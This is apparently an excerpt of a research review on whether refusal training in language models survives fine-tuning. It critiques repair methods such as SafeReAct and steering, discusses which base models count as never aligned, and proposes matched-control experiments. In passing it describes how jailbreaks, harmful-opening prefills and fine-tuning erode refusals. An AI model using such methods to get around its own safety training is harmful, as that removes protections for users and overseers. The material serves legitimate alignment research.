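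The random removal is a useful control for general damage, but it is not a fair match because only the targeted removal spares the neurons that matter most on the safety data. The two removals may also differ in size, since the targeted one could cover from 10% to 40% of neurons, depending on how much the two lists overlap. More seriously, the researchers chose the two cut-offs by how safe the resulting model was on JailbreakBench, one of the benchmarks on which they then report the improvement. A removal tuned this way might make a never-aligned model safer too.

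The repair method SafeReAct trains small added weight matrices so that the full model's activations on harmful requests resemble those of the pruned model when it is also given a reminder not to generate harmful content. In four reasoning models, this reduced harmful answers on both benchmarks to 0% or 1%, and accuracy in mathematics fell by no more than two points. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most two points in the models tested for them. The repair is impressive and appears highly selective. Whether it recovers safety behavior, rather than adding it, depends on whether the models had that behavior before their reasoning training.

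### Where the R1 models came from

R1-7B and R1-8B probably do not descend from any aligned model. The SafeReAct researchers mention in passing that the R1-distilled models were "not trained on aligned LLMs", which is hard to reconcile with their references to original safety mechanisms. DeepSeek's licence notes, as reproduced by the hosting company Novita AI, trace R1-8B to "Llama3.1-8B-Base". For R1-7B they name only the Qwen-2.5 series, but *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's work, lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting model. That name lacks "Instruct", which suggests a base checkpoint. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), uses the same naming convention for the previous generation, treating Qwen2-Math-7B as a base model and listing Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct separately.

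Sources disagree about which model R1-8B was trained from. NVIDIA, which also hosts R1-8B, lists Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which is safety-trained. DeepSeek's licence notes deserve more weight because DeepSeek made the model, but researchers should resolve the disagreement before using R1-8B as a control. The label "R1-distilled" doesn't show whether a model started from a base model, because according to the same notes, the 70-billion-parameter Llama version started from an Instruct model.

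If both smaller models started from base checkpoints, pretraining is one of only two possible sources of their "original" safety. Llama-3.1-8B, the likely ancestor of R1-8B, refuses some harmful requests even without steering, and R1-8B may have inherited this tendency.

The other is distillation. DeepSeek trained the Qwen versions on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1. If DeepSeek-R1 declined some requests in those samples, the Qwen versions learned to refuse while they learned to reason. There is a hint of this in the tests on harmless requests, where the SafeReAct researchers found that "the original R1" also refused most of the requests that the repaired models refused, such as requests for political positions. They guess that R1 has a strict safety policy of its own. A model that picked up such a policy in distillation has had some safety training, but the masking explanation would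 need revising, because the training that supposedly hid the safety mechanism would also have supplied it.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) uses R1-7B in the opposite role, as its unaligned model. The aligned model is RealSafe-R1-7B, which has the same architecture and was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples. The researchers copied weights from the aligned model into R1-7B and counted refusals on 100 harmful requests that only the aligned model had refused. Copying all the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, produced 61 refusals. Copying the attention weights, which combine information across tokens, produced 8. On 100 harmless requests chosen in a similar way, the counts were 33 and 2.

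These counts are of little use for judging ordinary requests, because Zong and colleagues kept only requests on which the two models disagreed. The source of the refusals is also clear, since the weights came from a safety-trained model. Yet the researchers write of "recovering" refusal in a model they believe never had it.

One paper treats R1-7B as having hidden safety, and another treats it as having none. Neither label is quite right. The model had some safe behaviour before any repair, since it gave harmful answers to only 29% of AdvBench requests, but there is no good evidence that it had a safety mechanism before its reasoning training. If it was never aligned, the fall in harmful answers from 45% to 1% on JailbreakBench under SafeReAct is a false positive for retained safety.

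A comparison in the SafeReAct results supports this suspicion. OpenThinker-7B is a reasoning model of the same size, but it started from the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers applied SafeReAct and two older repairs to both models. Circuit-Breaker disrupts a model's activations on harmful requests, and SafeChain trains the model on safe answers written with reasoning. The table shows the models' harmful answers on JailbreakBench.

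| Model | Starting point | No repair | Circuit-Breaker | SafeChain | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | Probably a base model | 45% | 47% | 8% | 1% |
| OpenThinker-7B | Aligned model | 43% | 41% | 9% | 0% |

If OpenThinker-7B had kept much of its ancestor's safety training, it should have been safer than R1-7B to begin with, or easier to repair. It was hardly safer and hardly easier to repair. But the comparison has serious limits, since the two models learned to reason from different data, and SafeReAct brings both so close to zero that it could hide a real difference. A difference would be easier to see with the safety prompts, but the researchers report those results only for R1-7B and R1-8B.

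SafeReAct also worked on a finance model built on Llama-3.1-Instruct, lowering harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 47% to 3%. This model did start with safety training that was later eroded, so some of it may well have survived. But SafeReAct works equally well on R1-7B, so its success on the finance model doesn't show whether any did.

### Signals that survive 100 harmless examples

Guo and colleagues started from models that were certainly aligned and gave them extra safety training, either light (256 examples) or heavy (about 10,000). The models lost their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The researchers claim that fine-tuning leaves the safety-relevant representations intact and disrupts only the route from those representations to the output.

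They looked for the surviving signal with a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer, as though the model had to choose its next token there. At each layer ℓ they computed a margin:

m_ℓ = (highest score of any refusal token) − (highest score of any compliance token).

In the heavily trained model, the margin became positive in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, so the margin stayed negative. The researchers take this to show that the refusal signal survived but was weaker than the compliance signal.

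A base model might produce similar curves. The base model Llama-3.1-8B refuses some harmful requests, so refusal tokens presumably gain some score in its late layers too, even though it usually complies. Guo and colleagues compared the eroded model only with the aligned one, so their curves show that a refusal signal was present after fine-tuning, but not that it was stronger than it would have been without safety training.

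Next they copied activations between the two models at the position where the answer begins. They measured the effect of copying layer ℓ by

Effect(ℓ) = (m_patched − m_eroded) / (m_aligned − m_eroded),

where each m is the margin at the output. Copying the final layer's activation from the aligned model into the eroded one restored 96.9% of the difference. The reverse copy wiped out the aligned model's preference for refusal.

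These results are weaker support than they seem, because they follow almost automatically from copying the aligned model's activation at the final layer. A model computes its next-token scores directly from that activation, so after the copy the eroded model only has to apply its own output weights, which 100 examples can hardly have changed much. A base model would probably also come close to 100% if its output weights resembled the aligned model's. Copies at earlier layers are more informative, because the receiving model still has to turn the activation into a refusal. The effect was smaller there and grew with depth.

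The researchers' measurements of the weights are slightly more informative. They estimated how sharply the probability of a refusal changes when the weights change slightly, which they call *sharpness*. Heavy safety training had lowered sharpness by roughly a factor of 100 across most layers. Fine-tuning then raised it 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a control task of science questions. In most of the middle layers, however, the eroded model's sharpness stayed below its level before the extra safety training. That could be a surviving trace of the training, but the 100 Alpaca examples also lowered sharpness in the middle layers. Measuring a model trained on the Alpaca examples without the extra safety training would show how much of the reduction came from the safety training.

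### Recovery from ten examples

Refusal also came back quickly under retraining. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to return attack success to 0% in both the Llama and Qwen models. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues see this speed as a sign that the original representations were still there.

Here the intervention could itself produce refusals, because the examples teach the model to refuse. The argument therefore has to rest on how few examples are needed, and we don't know how many a never-aligned model would need. The number might be small, since a handful of examples in the prompt helped base models a lot in the URIAL experiments. The missing comparison is to give a never-aligned model the same ten examples. Mandal and Gottwald made the equivalent comparison with image generators.

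The ten examples may also have taught the models to refuse indiscriminately, which could account for the 0%. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests. They did find that the recovery mostly preserved general ability, though one heavily trained Llama model lost 10.6 points on a set of yes-or-no questions.

### Light and heavy safety training

Guo and colleagues' best evidence for retention is in their results with a refusal opening. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

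| Extra safety training | Before fine-tuning | After 100 Alpaca examples | With a refusal opening added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | Not reported |
| Light | 0% | 85.7% | 34.9% |
| Heavy | 0% | 59.6% | 2.1% |

Their premise that a fixed opening adds no safety knowledge is true in the sense that the words "I'm sorry" don't indicate which requests are harmful. But every request in the experiment was harmful, so a model could score well without knowing this, just by continuing any refusal it was given, as base models do.

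The contrast between light and heavy safety training is harder to dismiss. Both models started from the same base model, had the same later fine-tuning on 100 examples, and were given the same refusal opening. The opening eliminated 59% of harmful answers in the lightly trained model and 96% in the heavily trained one. Pretraining and the opening can't explain that gap because the models shared both, so something that heavy safety training put into the weights must have survived the fine-tuning.

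What survived is less clear. The heavily trained model was trained on about 10,000 refusals written by GPT-4o, so it had far more practice than the lightly trained model at carrying a refusal through to the end. This habit would count as retained safety by the definition used here, but it need not involve recognising harm. The heavily trained model was also somewhat weaker after fine-tuning, scoring 47.2% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 52.5% for the lightly trained model. This weakness might explain some of its failures to give harmful answers, though a 5-point difference seems unlikely to account for much of such a large gap.

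Without the opening, the amount of safety training does not reliably predict how much refusal remains visible after fine-tuning. The lightly trained Llama model ended up less safe than the one with no extra training (85.7% against 75.4%), and so did the lightly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (72.4% against 63.6%). Even the heavily trained Qwen model ended up slightly less safe than the one with no extra training, at 67.5%. The opening seems to reveal a difference that does not show in ordinary answers, as one would expect if some safety training were hidden. But this evidence comes from one pair of Llama models, and the comparison does not include a model with no safety training at all.

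Two other benchmarks allow a rough estimate of how much of the extra training remains visible. With the untreated Llama model as the lower reference point, the formula from the previous section, (X − B) / (A − B), gives

WildChat: (27.0 − 16.0) / (64.2 − 16.0) = 23%

StrongREJECT: (47.0 − 44.8) / (90.5 − 44.8) = 5%

These shares are probably too low, because the untreated model was not trained on the 100 Alpaca examples, which would have lowered its scores too. They also concern only the extra safety training that the researchers added, and don't measure how much of Meta's own training survived.

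### Safety imported from the aligned model

Chhabra and colleagues suggest, based on the success of their weight edit, that fine-tuning preserves "a shared geometric structure for refusal". The edit imports its direction from the aligned model, but it works only if the later layers respond to that direction, and the eroded model might have kept that response. However, the 2024 steering experiments showed that base models also respond to imported directions.

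For the medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the researchers also measured how strongly the edited layer pushes activations along the imported direction and along the model's own direction when the model processes harmful requests. For both directions, the push was about a quarter weaker than in the aligned model, almost entirely because the edited layer received a weaker signal from earlier layers rather than because its own weights had changed.

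About three quarters of the push therefore survived fine-tuning, which looks like a direct measurement of retention. Again it lacks a lower reference point. If the base model Llama-2-7B pushes half as strongly as the aligned model along the same direction, then

(0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 50%

of what later training added has survived. If the base model's push is also three quarters of the aligned model's, the answer is zero. Chhabra and colleagues had everything they needed to take this measurement except a base model in the experiment.

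Their control direction was the difference between the medical model's refusal direction and the aligned model's. Injecting it lowered the success rate of the character-string attack to 4%, the same rate as with the aligned direction. But it also raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 0% to 3%, so it was hardly restoring safety in general. Any sizeable disturbance of the right layer may therefore account for part of the resistance to this attack.

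The paper's best evidence of retained safety comes from the fine-tuned models before any intervention. Four of the five complied with 0% or 1% of plain AdvBench requests. Only the finance version of Gemma, at 21%, had noticeably stopped refusing them. The others failed mainly under jailbreaks or on harmful requests from their own field. Some base models refuse AdvBench requests almost as often, but the Llama base models tested so far refuse far less often. The medical, legal and finance versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat each complied with none of the 100 requests, so they had very probably kept much of their safety training.

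### Does recovery follow the strength of alignment?

A retained mechanism should be easier to reactivate in a model that had more of it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) claim to have found this pattern. They use harmful openings, the reverse of refusal openings. An attacker writes up to thousands of tokens of a harmful answer, and the model continues it. After 500 such tokens, Gemma-2-9B-IT refused to continue in 0.4% of AdvBench cases.

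Their first remedy uses the *assistant header*, the few special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn in a chat. They insert the header again in the middle of the answer, let the model write up to 20 more tokens, and stop the answer if those tokens contain a refusal. With this change, Gemma refused in 90.8% of the AdvBench cases, and in 79% to 94% across four benchmarks. This is a more demanding test than "I'm sorry" because the header contains no words of refusal, so the model has to begin the refusal as well as complete it.

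The second remedy uses a probe to read the activations at the inserted header and stops the answer if the probe detects harm, rather than asking the model to refuse. The probe was trained on 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations. This worked in 99.7% to 100% of cases with Gemma. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, it still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers that began with 100 tokens of harmful text, and after fine-tuning on harmful answers it stopped about 90%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a strong safety representation persists even when fine-tuning appears to have erased alignment.

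Their tests also included R1-7B. The header worked less well there than in better-aligned models, where the refusal rate mostly exceeded 95%, but the probe again came close to 100%. The researchers infer that R1-7B "retains" a strong safety representation that its answers do not show. If R1-7B began as a base model, a simpler explanation is that the probe detects harmful content, which a model can represent without safety training. The probe's success in R1-7B then suggests that it would succeed in almost any competent model, so its continued success in the fine-tuned Gemma is not evidence that safety training survived.

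The weaker result with the header is more interesting because R1-7B, which was probably never aligned, responds less than the aligned models do. We would expect this if the aligned models had retained their safety, so header insertion is a more promising test than the probe. But R1-7B is also trained to reason at length before answering, and Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in only the next 20 tokens. A reasoning model could use all 20 to consider the request and refuse later. They themselves say that a rival method, which asks the model to judge its own answer, fails on reasoning models because it needs long generations.

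Zhang and colleagues also link recovery to the strength of alignment, but they only describe models as better or less well aligned. They do not score each model's alignment separately and plot recovery against it. The models come from different families and developers, so even a clear trend could reflect differences in how the models handle the header. Gemma 2 9B without chat training would be a better comparison than R1-7B, because it shares the aligned Gemma's pretraining and does not reason before answering.

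### The missing three-model experiment

None of these studies applies the same intervention to an aligned model, an eroded version of it and a never-aligned relative. The table shows which kinds of model received each study's main intervention.

| Study | Aligned | Eroded | Never-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* | None reported | OpenThinker-7B, finance Llama | R1-7B and perhaps R1-8B, not intended as controls |
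| Guo and colleagues | None reported | Llama and Qwen after harmless fine-tuning | None |
| Chhabra and colleagues | None reported | Five specialist models | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma, Llama and others | Gemma and Llama after further fine-tuning | R1-7B, probably, not intended as a control |
| Zong and colleagues | Source of the weights only | None | R1-7B, probably, and Llama-3.1-8B |

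Zhang and colleagues come closest to filling a row, but their three kinds of model are not all from the same family. *ALIGNBEAM* applies the same method to eroded models and a base model, but the safety comes from an aligned helper model.

Gemma 2 9B, Gemma-2-9B-IT and the finance version that Chhabra and colleagues repaired already form such a family, so a shortage of models does not explain the gap.

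## Which models count as never aligned?

Few recent base models are never-aligned in the strictest sense, because their pretraining data may already contain refusals or text written by aligned models. For testing whether safety training survived, however, it matters more that the control was trained the same way as the eroded model, apart from safety training, than that its pretraining data was free of such text.

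### How refusals get into pretraining

The most obvious way for refusals to enter a base model's training data is through web pages. People have posted chatbot conversations online since ChatGPT's release, so a developer who collected web pages after that probably collected some refusals.

Developers also pretrain on text that other models wrote. In Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) state that earlier Qwen models filtered the pretraining data and wrote some of it, but they don't specify which models or how much. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) names Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an aligned model, as one source of synthetic pretraining data. The fully public pretraining data described in *K2-V2* (2025) includes about 950 billion words of questions and answers that Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, generated from existing documents.

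Some developers add instruction data directly to pretraining. Yang and colleagues mixed "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into Qwen2's pretraining to improve instruction following, and they write that previous Qwen models also had such data. They still describe the resulting base models as "unaligned to human preferences", which is consistent if "unaligned" only means that the models had no separate alignment stage. Tencent did something similar for the model in *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), generating instructions, making them harder, generating responses and filtering the results. Neither report states what share of the answers are refusals, and it could be zero.

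For Gemma 2, Google instead filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data so that even the base models would produce less harmful content, according to *Gemma 2* (2024). It reused the filters from the first Gemma models, which *Gemma* (2024) describes as a mixture of simple rules and classifiers. Filtering adds no refusals, but it can make them a larger share of the remaining text. Suppose a collection contains 100 harmful requests, 10 followed by a refusal and 90 by an answer. If a filter deletes 60 of the answered requests, refusals rise from 10% to 25% of the continuations.

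Experiments give little support to filtering as the main cause of refusal, though. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web data, then gave them all the same safety training and fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Attacks then succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model pretrained on unfiltered data and 43.8% of the time against the one pretrained only on the safest text. The researchers suggest that a model pretrained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Their models are small and their filter may be much stricter than Google's, so Gemma 2 could still be an exception.

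Gemma 2 9B might also have learned to refuse from another model's predictions. Google trained it by distillation, minimising

−Σ P_T(x | c) log P_S(x | c),

where the sum runs over possible next tokens x, c is the preceding text, P_T is a larger teacher model's probability and P_S is the student's. If the teacher gives "sorry" a probability of 30% after some harmful request, training pushes the student towards 30% whatever word the text actually contains. An aligned teacher could therefore pass on a tendency to refuse through text that contains no refusals. The report doesn't state whether the teacher had safety training. This gap matters because Gemma 2 9B is the obvious control for the finance model that Chhabra and colleagues repaired.

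### The dispute over Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA 1

Readers of the 2024 steering experiments soon asked whether the three models were really base models. One suspected that the developers had given them some safety fine-tuning before release. A critic pointed instead to the passages on pretraining data in the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 reports. The evidence for Qwen was indirect because the experiments used Qwen 1.5, but the Qwen2 report's remark about previous Qwen models makes it likely that Qwen 1.5 was also pretrained on instruction data. For Gemma, the critic guessed that filtering explained the refusals better than leaked ChatGPT answers did.

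The critic later withdrew the comment because it didn't explain why LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests. Over 80% of LLaMA 1's training data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) dates the model's snapshots to between 2017 and 2020, so ChatGPT can't have written any of that portion. The critic kept the weaker claim that filtered and synthetic data plausibly help explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently and follow instructions better.

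This weaker claim seems right, since newer kinds of data could still have affected Qwen or Gemma even though LLaMA 1 refused. Training on older web text doesn't guarantee frequent refusal either, since Pythia 12B had a low refusal rate with plain labels.

Part of the disagreement was about the word "base". One reader argued that a model trained on filtered data, or on instructions added late in pretraining, has still only learned to predict the next token. Another replied that the dispute was about whether the text came from the internet, not about the training objective. This report defines a base model by its training objective, so Qwen and Gemma qualify. Whether they are never-aligned also depends on their training data.

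### Safety text at the end of pretraining

A small amount of late pretraining data can affect how much refusal a model later loses. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

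All the copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included some safety data, and then the same preference training on 60,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The preference training did not target safety, but it reduced refusal. The table gives averages over three sets of harmful requests and three training runs, and includes a copy that went straight to fine-tuning.

| Final 500 million tokens | Refusal after supervised fine-tuning | Refusal lost in preference training |
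|---|---|---|
| None added | 87.6% | 37.8 points |
| Web text | 89.5% | 32.2 points |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 points |

Before preference training, the model with safety text refused slightly less often than the model with web text, but its refusal rate then fell by 8.2 points less. When the researchers replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors, both models learned the arithmetic equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the model with web text and 6.1 points in the one with safety text. In a second model family, Pythia, preference training reduced refusal by 25.3 points with web text and 10.5 points with safety text, although those two models' initial refusal rates were further apart.

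The order of the data mattered too. Lu and colleagues trained two copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over the three sets of requests, the copy trained on the safety text last lost 20.9 points, and the copy trained on it first lost 35.9.

The number of refusals in the training text also did not predict the result. Training one copy on documents about norms and how AI models should behave gave it no consistent protection, even though those documents contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. A researcher who judged a base model's exposure by searching its data for "I cannot" could therefore rank these two sources in the wrong order.

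The safety text mostly preserved a general readiness to refuse. In a check with freshly generated answers, it preserved 13.5 points of refusal on requests that only look harmful, compared with 3.1 to 13.2 points on four sets of harmful requests. The advantage would largely disappear under a measure like selective gain, which subtracts refusals of harmless requests.

The effect also shrank as prior training grew. When the researchers added the 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion, the advantage of safety text fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, though results varied a lot between runs. After about 4 trillion tokens, it was 0.5. Such a short stretch of training would probably make little difference to a fully trained commercial model. But developers often change the data towards the end of pretraining, as Google did for the first Gemma models, and that final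 stage can be much longer. If it includes answers from aligned models, they appear where the researchers found the most influence.

All of these models had safety data in supervised fine-tuning, so none of them counts as never aligned. Nobody tried to recover their lost refusals by steering or prompting. The experiment does show that the refusals of two models with nearly equal refusal rates can erode differently because of differences in pretraining data. A control from another model family could differ from an eroded model for the same reason.

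### Never aligned to what degree?

Base models range from those whose pretraining data contained only human-written refusals to those whose developers deliberately taught them to refuse. LLaMA 1 is near the first end, and Qwen2, which was pretrained partly on synthetic text and instruction data, is somewhere in between. SafeLM is at the other end. Maini and colleagues turned harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant politely declines and explains why, and added these to its pretraining data along with rewritten pages and moral lessons. Before any instruction tuning, SafeLM had an attack success rate of 11%, compared with 44% after standard pretraining. That version fits the usual definition of a base model, but it would be odd to call it never-aligned.

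No obvious point on this range separates never-aligned models from the rest. In fine-tuning, a little safety data can have a large effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a training set with about 5% refusals often produced safe answers to around 95% of toxic prompts. In pretraining, the amount of safety data doesn't reliably predict how safe a model will be. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, introduced the same kinds of safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. With ordinary sampling, the later starts produced the safest base models, although those models were trained on less safety data. A model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe.

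A base model can be a useful control even if its pretraining data contained chatbot transcripts. An eroded model built from that base was trained on the same transcripts, so comparing the two removes most of any effect they had on refusal. A cleaner control from another family would be worse for measuring the eroded model's retained safety, because the transcripts' effect would be mistaken for part of it. LLaMA 1 is the better choice for testing whether a model can learn to refuse without training on text from aligned models.

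If the control is a model like SafeLM, the comparison also subtracts safety that the developers deliberately added during pretraining. It can still test whether the safety training added after pretraining survived, but it would understate how much of the developers' whole safety effort survived. A study should therefore report what is known about the control's pretraining data, especially the data used last, and whether the eroded model was pretrained on the same data.

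### Comparing the candidates

The choice of control determines which other explanations for the eroded model's refusals remain open.

| Candidate control | What it shares with the eroded model | What differs besides safety training |
|---|---|---|
| The eroded model's own base checkpoint | Architecture, size and pretraining | Instruction tuning and later fine-tuning |
| An older model from before chatbots | Perhaps size and general architecture | Pretraining, ability, instruction tuning and later fine-tuning |
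| A base model with fully open data | Pretraining, if it comes from the same family | Instruction tuning and later fine-tuning, and pretraining if the family differs |
| An "uncensored" model | The ability to follow instructions, sometimes pretraining | Often training to comply, and it may once have been aligned |
| An instruction-tuned model without safety data | The ability to follow instructions, sometimes pretraining | Later fine-tuning, and usually the instruction data |
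| A matched twin | Pretraining, instruction tuning and later fine-tuning | Nothing, if the match is exact |

The eroded model's own base checkpoint is usually the easiest good option, but it isn't always available. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that Alibaba has not released one for Qwen 3 32B. Researchers can search fully open training data for refusals, but open data may still contain them. K2-V2's pretraining data, for example, includes synthetic questions and answers.

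An uncensored model is a risky control because, as with the Dolphin models, you can't tell from its name whether it was ever aligned. If it was, it may retain some safety training. If its developers instead trained a base model to answer harmful requests, it has learned a resistance to refusing that the eroded model may lack. It could then recover refusal less often than a fair control would, making retained safety in the eroded model look more likely than it is. The starting checkpoint can be uncertain even when the developer is well known, as the R1-distilled models discussed earlier show.

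Instruction-tuning data may still contain refusals after the safety data is removed. For example, the Gemma 2 developers included examples of hedging and refusing in order to reduce false statements, and refusals for lack of knowledge have partly the same internal basis as safety refusals. If the eroded model was trained on such examples, its control should be too. Removing every refusal would make the comparison test something broader than whether safety training survived.

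### The matched twin and the two-by-two design

An eroded model differs from its base checkpoint because its developers taught it to follow instructions, gave it safety training and later fine-tuned it for another purpose. Any of these changes, or a combination of them, could cause a difference in recovery between the two.

Comparing an eroded model with its base checkpoint can overstate the effect of safety training. In the earlier invented example, the eroded model had a selective gain of 57 points under steering. If its base checkpoint gains 18 points and its matched twin gains 45, the eroded model is 39 points ahead of the base checkpoint. But 27 of those points come from instruction tuning and later fine-tuning, which the twin has also had, so only 12 can be due to safety training. The comparison can also understate the effect. If later fine-tuning had taught both models to comply and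 the twin gained only 10 points, safety training would account for 47 points rather than 39.

A two-by-two design separates safety training from later fine-tuning. All four models start from the same base checkpoint and have the same instruction tuning.

| | No later fine-tuning | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **No safety training** | Helpful-only model | Matched twin |
| **Safety training** | Aligned model | Eroded model |

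The left-hand column shows what safety training contributed before later fine-tuning, and the right-hand column shows what it still contributes afterward. Most published studies compare only the results in the bottom row, which show how much refusal the aligned model lost but not how much there would have been without safety training.

With all four models, the share of safety training's effect that survived is

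(eroded − twin) / (aligned − helpful-only).

Suppose the refusal rates without steering are 25% for the eroded model, 10% for the twin, 95% for the aligned model and 20% for the helpful-only model. The share is (25 − 10) / (95 − 20), or 20%. Someone without a twin might use the helpful-only model as the lower reference in both subtractions and get (25 − 20) / (95 − 20), or 7%. That would be too low, because later fine-tuning also reduced the refusal that came from other sources. The rough estimates from Guo and colleagues' results are probably too low for the same reason.

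Deleting the safety examples would leave the twin with less training. In the final-window experiment, the copy trained on no extra text lost 5.6 points more refusal than the copy trained on ordinary web text, which suggests that the amount of training can matter. Replacing each safety example with a harmless one of similar length is safer. Using helpful answers to the same harmful requests as replacements for the refusals would be a mistake, because it would teach the twin to comply, making it an uncensored model.

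Safety training can also happen at more than one stage. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google trained the model on answers written mostly by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning from human preferences, and finally averaged several versions of the model. Outsiders can't remove only the safety part of this process, so they can't build an exact never-aligned counterpart to the finance model of Chhabra and colleagues. They could train all four models themselves from Gemma 2 9B, but the result would then be about their own safety training, which may be shallower than Google's. The finance model's base checkpoint is still a useful control because it allows a test of the real model, even if it leaves two explanations open.

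### Open models that make the design affordable

The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI are the best starting point for a full two-by-two study. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, released with their training data, code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3, released at the end of 2025, also comes with data, code and checkpoints for every stage of training. Researchers can therefore find the safety examples in the data and rerun the training without them.

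*WildTrace* (2026), which tests methods for detecting training data, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model for two epochs on Dolci-Instruct-SFT, the public instruction dataset for Olmo 3. A refusal study could reuse these settings to train an aligned model on the full dataset and a helpful-only model on a version with harmless examples in place of the safety ones. Fine-tuning a copy of each on the same finance data would then produce the eroded model and its matched twin. Preference training isn't essential, since the comparison of OLMo checkpoints described earlier found that supervised fine-tuning was enough to make the model refuse nearly all the selected harmful prompts.

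A smaller version would cost much less. Lu and colleagues trained on two A100 graphics processors, so a university group could repeat the design several times at one billion parameters. The group would need to replace the safety component of Lu and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning data for the helpful-only model and the twin. Models this small may behave differently from the larger ones in most refusal studies, so it would be worth checking whether the results hold at 7 billion parameters.

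Researchers who want to stay with Gemma can use very small training sets. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) tuned base models, including Gemma 2 9B, on 1,000 ordinary responses with 100, 200 or 500 refusals added. It also measured how often the tuned models refused harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. Tuning one copy of a base model on the 1,000 responses plus 100 refusals, and another on the same responses plus 100 more ordinary ones, would give an aligned model and its helpful-only counterpart.

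The Olmo 3 release also includes a ready-made alternative, RL-Zero 7B, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They skipped supervised fine-tuning, so the model was never trained on the refusals in that stage's data. But it also lacks the instruction tuning of a normal chat model, and it has had reinforcement learning that an eroded model may not have had. It would work better as an additional control than as a substitute for the twin.

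## How should the comparison be run and scored?

A fair comparison gives the eroded model and its control an equally good chance to refuse, and then separates the kinds of refusal they produce. Identical settings are not enough, because a steering strength or chat format that suits the eroded model may suit the control badly. A sound protocol has eight steps:

1. Write down the main score and the smallest difference that would count as a result. With dozens of layers and strengths available, a researcher who decides afterwards can probably find a setting that supports either conclusion.
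2. Split the prompts into one set for computing vectors, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. A setting looks better on the prompts that selected it than on new ones.
3. Find a text format in which each model answers ordinary harmless requests. Otherwise the control may fail only because it can't read the prompt.
4. Measure every model without the intervention. Selective gain needs this starting point, which also shows how much room a model has to refuse more.
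5. Search the same layers and strengths in every model, and pick each model's setting by the same rule. A control with worse tuning will look harder to steer than it is.
6. Repeat the steering with random vectors and with a vector unrelated to refusal. The random vectors show whether any push would have worked, and the unrelated one shows whether the control responds to steering at all.
7. Run the final test on the same prompts for every model, and hide from the judges which model wrote each answer. Shared prompts reduce chance error, and hidden names keep expectations out of the labels.
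8. Report the difference between the models with a margin of error, since small samples easily produce gaps of several points.

When testing safety prompts and refusal openings, researchers search over wordings instead of layers and strengths. In step 6, they use the earlier check with questions about cooking instead of the vectors.

### What "the same intervention" can mean

A researcher might restore an eroded model's refusals by adding a vector from its aligned ancestor. Giving the control the same treatment could then mean adding that vector, adding one computed from the control's own activations, or steering both models with equal strength relative to the size of their activations.

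Adding the same vector to both models tests whether they respond to the signal that the aligned model used. This test probably favours the eroded model, because it usually differs from the aligned one by only a short fine-tuning run. A base model might refuse just as readily under a slightly different vector. The method also requires models from the same family, because unrelated models don't share a coordinate system for their activations.

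Computing a fresh vector from each model brings in nothing from outside that model, but the models then no longer receive identical treatment, and one model's vector may be a poorer estimate. Using the same prompts and token position for both reduces this problem. The two methods test different things, so a study should run both.

Either way, the researcher still has to choose a steering strength, and raw strengths do not compare well across models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered two chat models along safety directions scaled to length one. Gemma-2-9B-IT refused every request in their test, harmful or harmless, at a strength of 100, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused nearly all of them at a strength of 2.5.

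One reason for such gaps is that activations differ in size. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that they grow with model size, and therefore sets the strength as a fraction of their length:

h' = h + c |h| r̂, where r̂ = r / |r|.

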